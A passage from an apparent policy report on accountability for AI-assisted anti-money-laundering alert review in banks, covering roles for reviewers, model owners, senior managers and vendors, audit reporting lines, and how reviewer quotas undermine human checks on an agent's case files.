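Banks also have a commercial reason to say that human review doesn't scale, because reviewers are expensive. They may still be right, but supervisors should ask what a bank will spend on audits and testing when it cuts case reviews. *It's Still Not Magic* (2026), a report from the IFoA, the British actuaries' professional body, says that being mostly right may be good enough for some tasks and dangerous for others. It is probably good enough for sorting alerts into queues. It is dangerous for reporting a customer who will never learn of the report, so a person should keep deciding those cases even if the process as a whole performs well.

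### Who answers for a mistake?

Making someone responsible for the whole process achieves little unless the bank also names who is responsible for each part. Mondaq's *The FSB's Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption* interprets the FSB's draft as calling for clear roles across business, technology, legal, compliance, risk and audit teams. With six teams involved, each may assume that another has checked the threshold. One senior manager should therefore answer for the result, while others answer for the parts they control.

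| Who | What they can fairly answer for | Records they need |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Examining the available evidence and giving honest reasons | The file exactly as it appeared at the time, what the reviewer opened, the reasons given, and that day's quota |
| Model owner (the employee responsible for the system) | Testing each version, fixing known faults and warning reviewers about them | Version history, test results including newly missed cases, and a list of incidents |
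| Senior manager | Thresholds, staffing, and the response to bad audit results | Unedited audit results, decisions with reasons, and requests for staff or time that were refused |
| Vendor | Providing the product it described and giving notice of changes | The contract, notices of updates, test results, and reports of faults at other customers |

A bank can't hand its legal duties to a vendor. If a vendor's update causes the model to clear sanctioned customers, the bank still has to answer to its regulator, although it may recover money under the contract. It should negotiate for advance notice of updates, the right to test them, and the option to keep the old version for a while. A small bank may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. The UK has a separate regime for critical suppliers, which gives regulators some direct oversight of the suppliers that banks depend on most. The Treasury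 expected to decide in 2026 which companies to designate first, according to Regulation Tomorrow.

Senior managers need to see bad results unaltered. If the auditors report to the executive whose budget depends on automatic closure, that executive could ignore the results, as managers did at Bank of America. The auditors should send their results directly to the board or to an independent risk team, and a manager who rejects a result should have to explain why in writing.

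The reviewer is the easiest person to blame because their name is on the case. Suppose a reviewer must clear 200 files a day, or one every two minutes. The agent's file on the repair shop leaves out the return address that six of the envelopes share, and the reviewer clicks "evidence reviewed" and closes the alert. A year later, the police break up the fraud ring. The bank's log shows one human decision, made by someone who confirmed that they had examined the evidence. It doesn't show who wrote the prompt or set the quota. A proper review takes 20 minutes, so the reviewer had time for about 20 a day, and whoever set the quota at 200 had in effect decided that most files would not be properly reviewed.

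The bank can test whether the reviewer was at fault by giving ten colleagues the same file, with the same two minutes and no hint that anything is wrong. If nine also close the alert, disciplining the reviewer won't prevent the next miss, and the bank should examine the quota and the agent's searches instead. The reviewer bears more responsibility if nine of the colleagues open the scans and find the return address.

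Reviewers also need a way to record that they couldn't review a case properly. A form that offers only "agree" and "disagree" forces them to judge evidence they haven't seen. With a third option, "not enough time or information to decide", the reviewer could have sent the repair shop's case to someone who had both. The bank should count how often reviewers choose this option and report the number to the manager who sets the quota.
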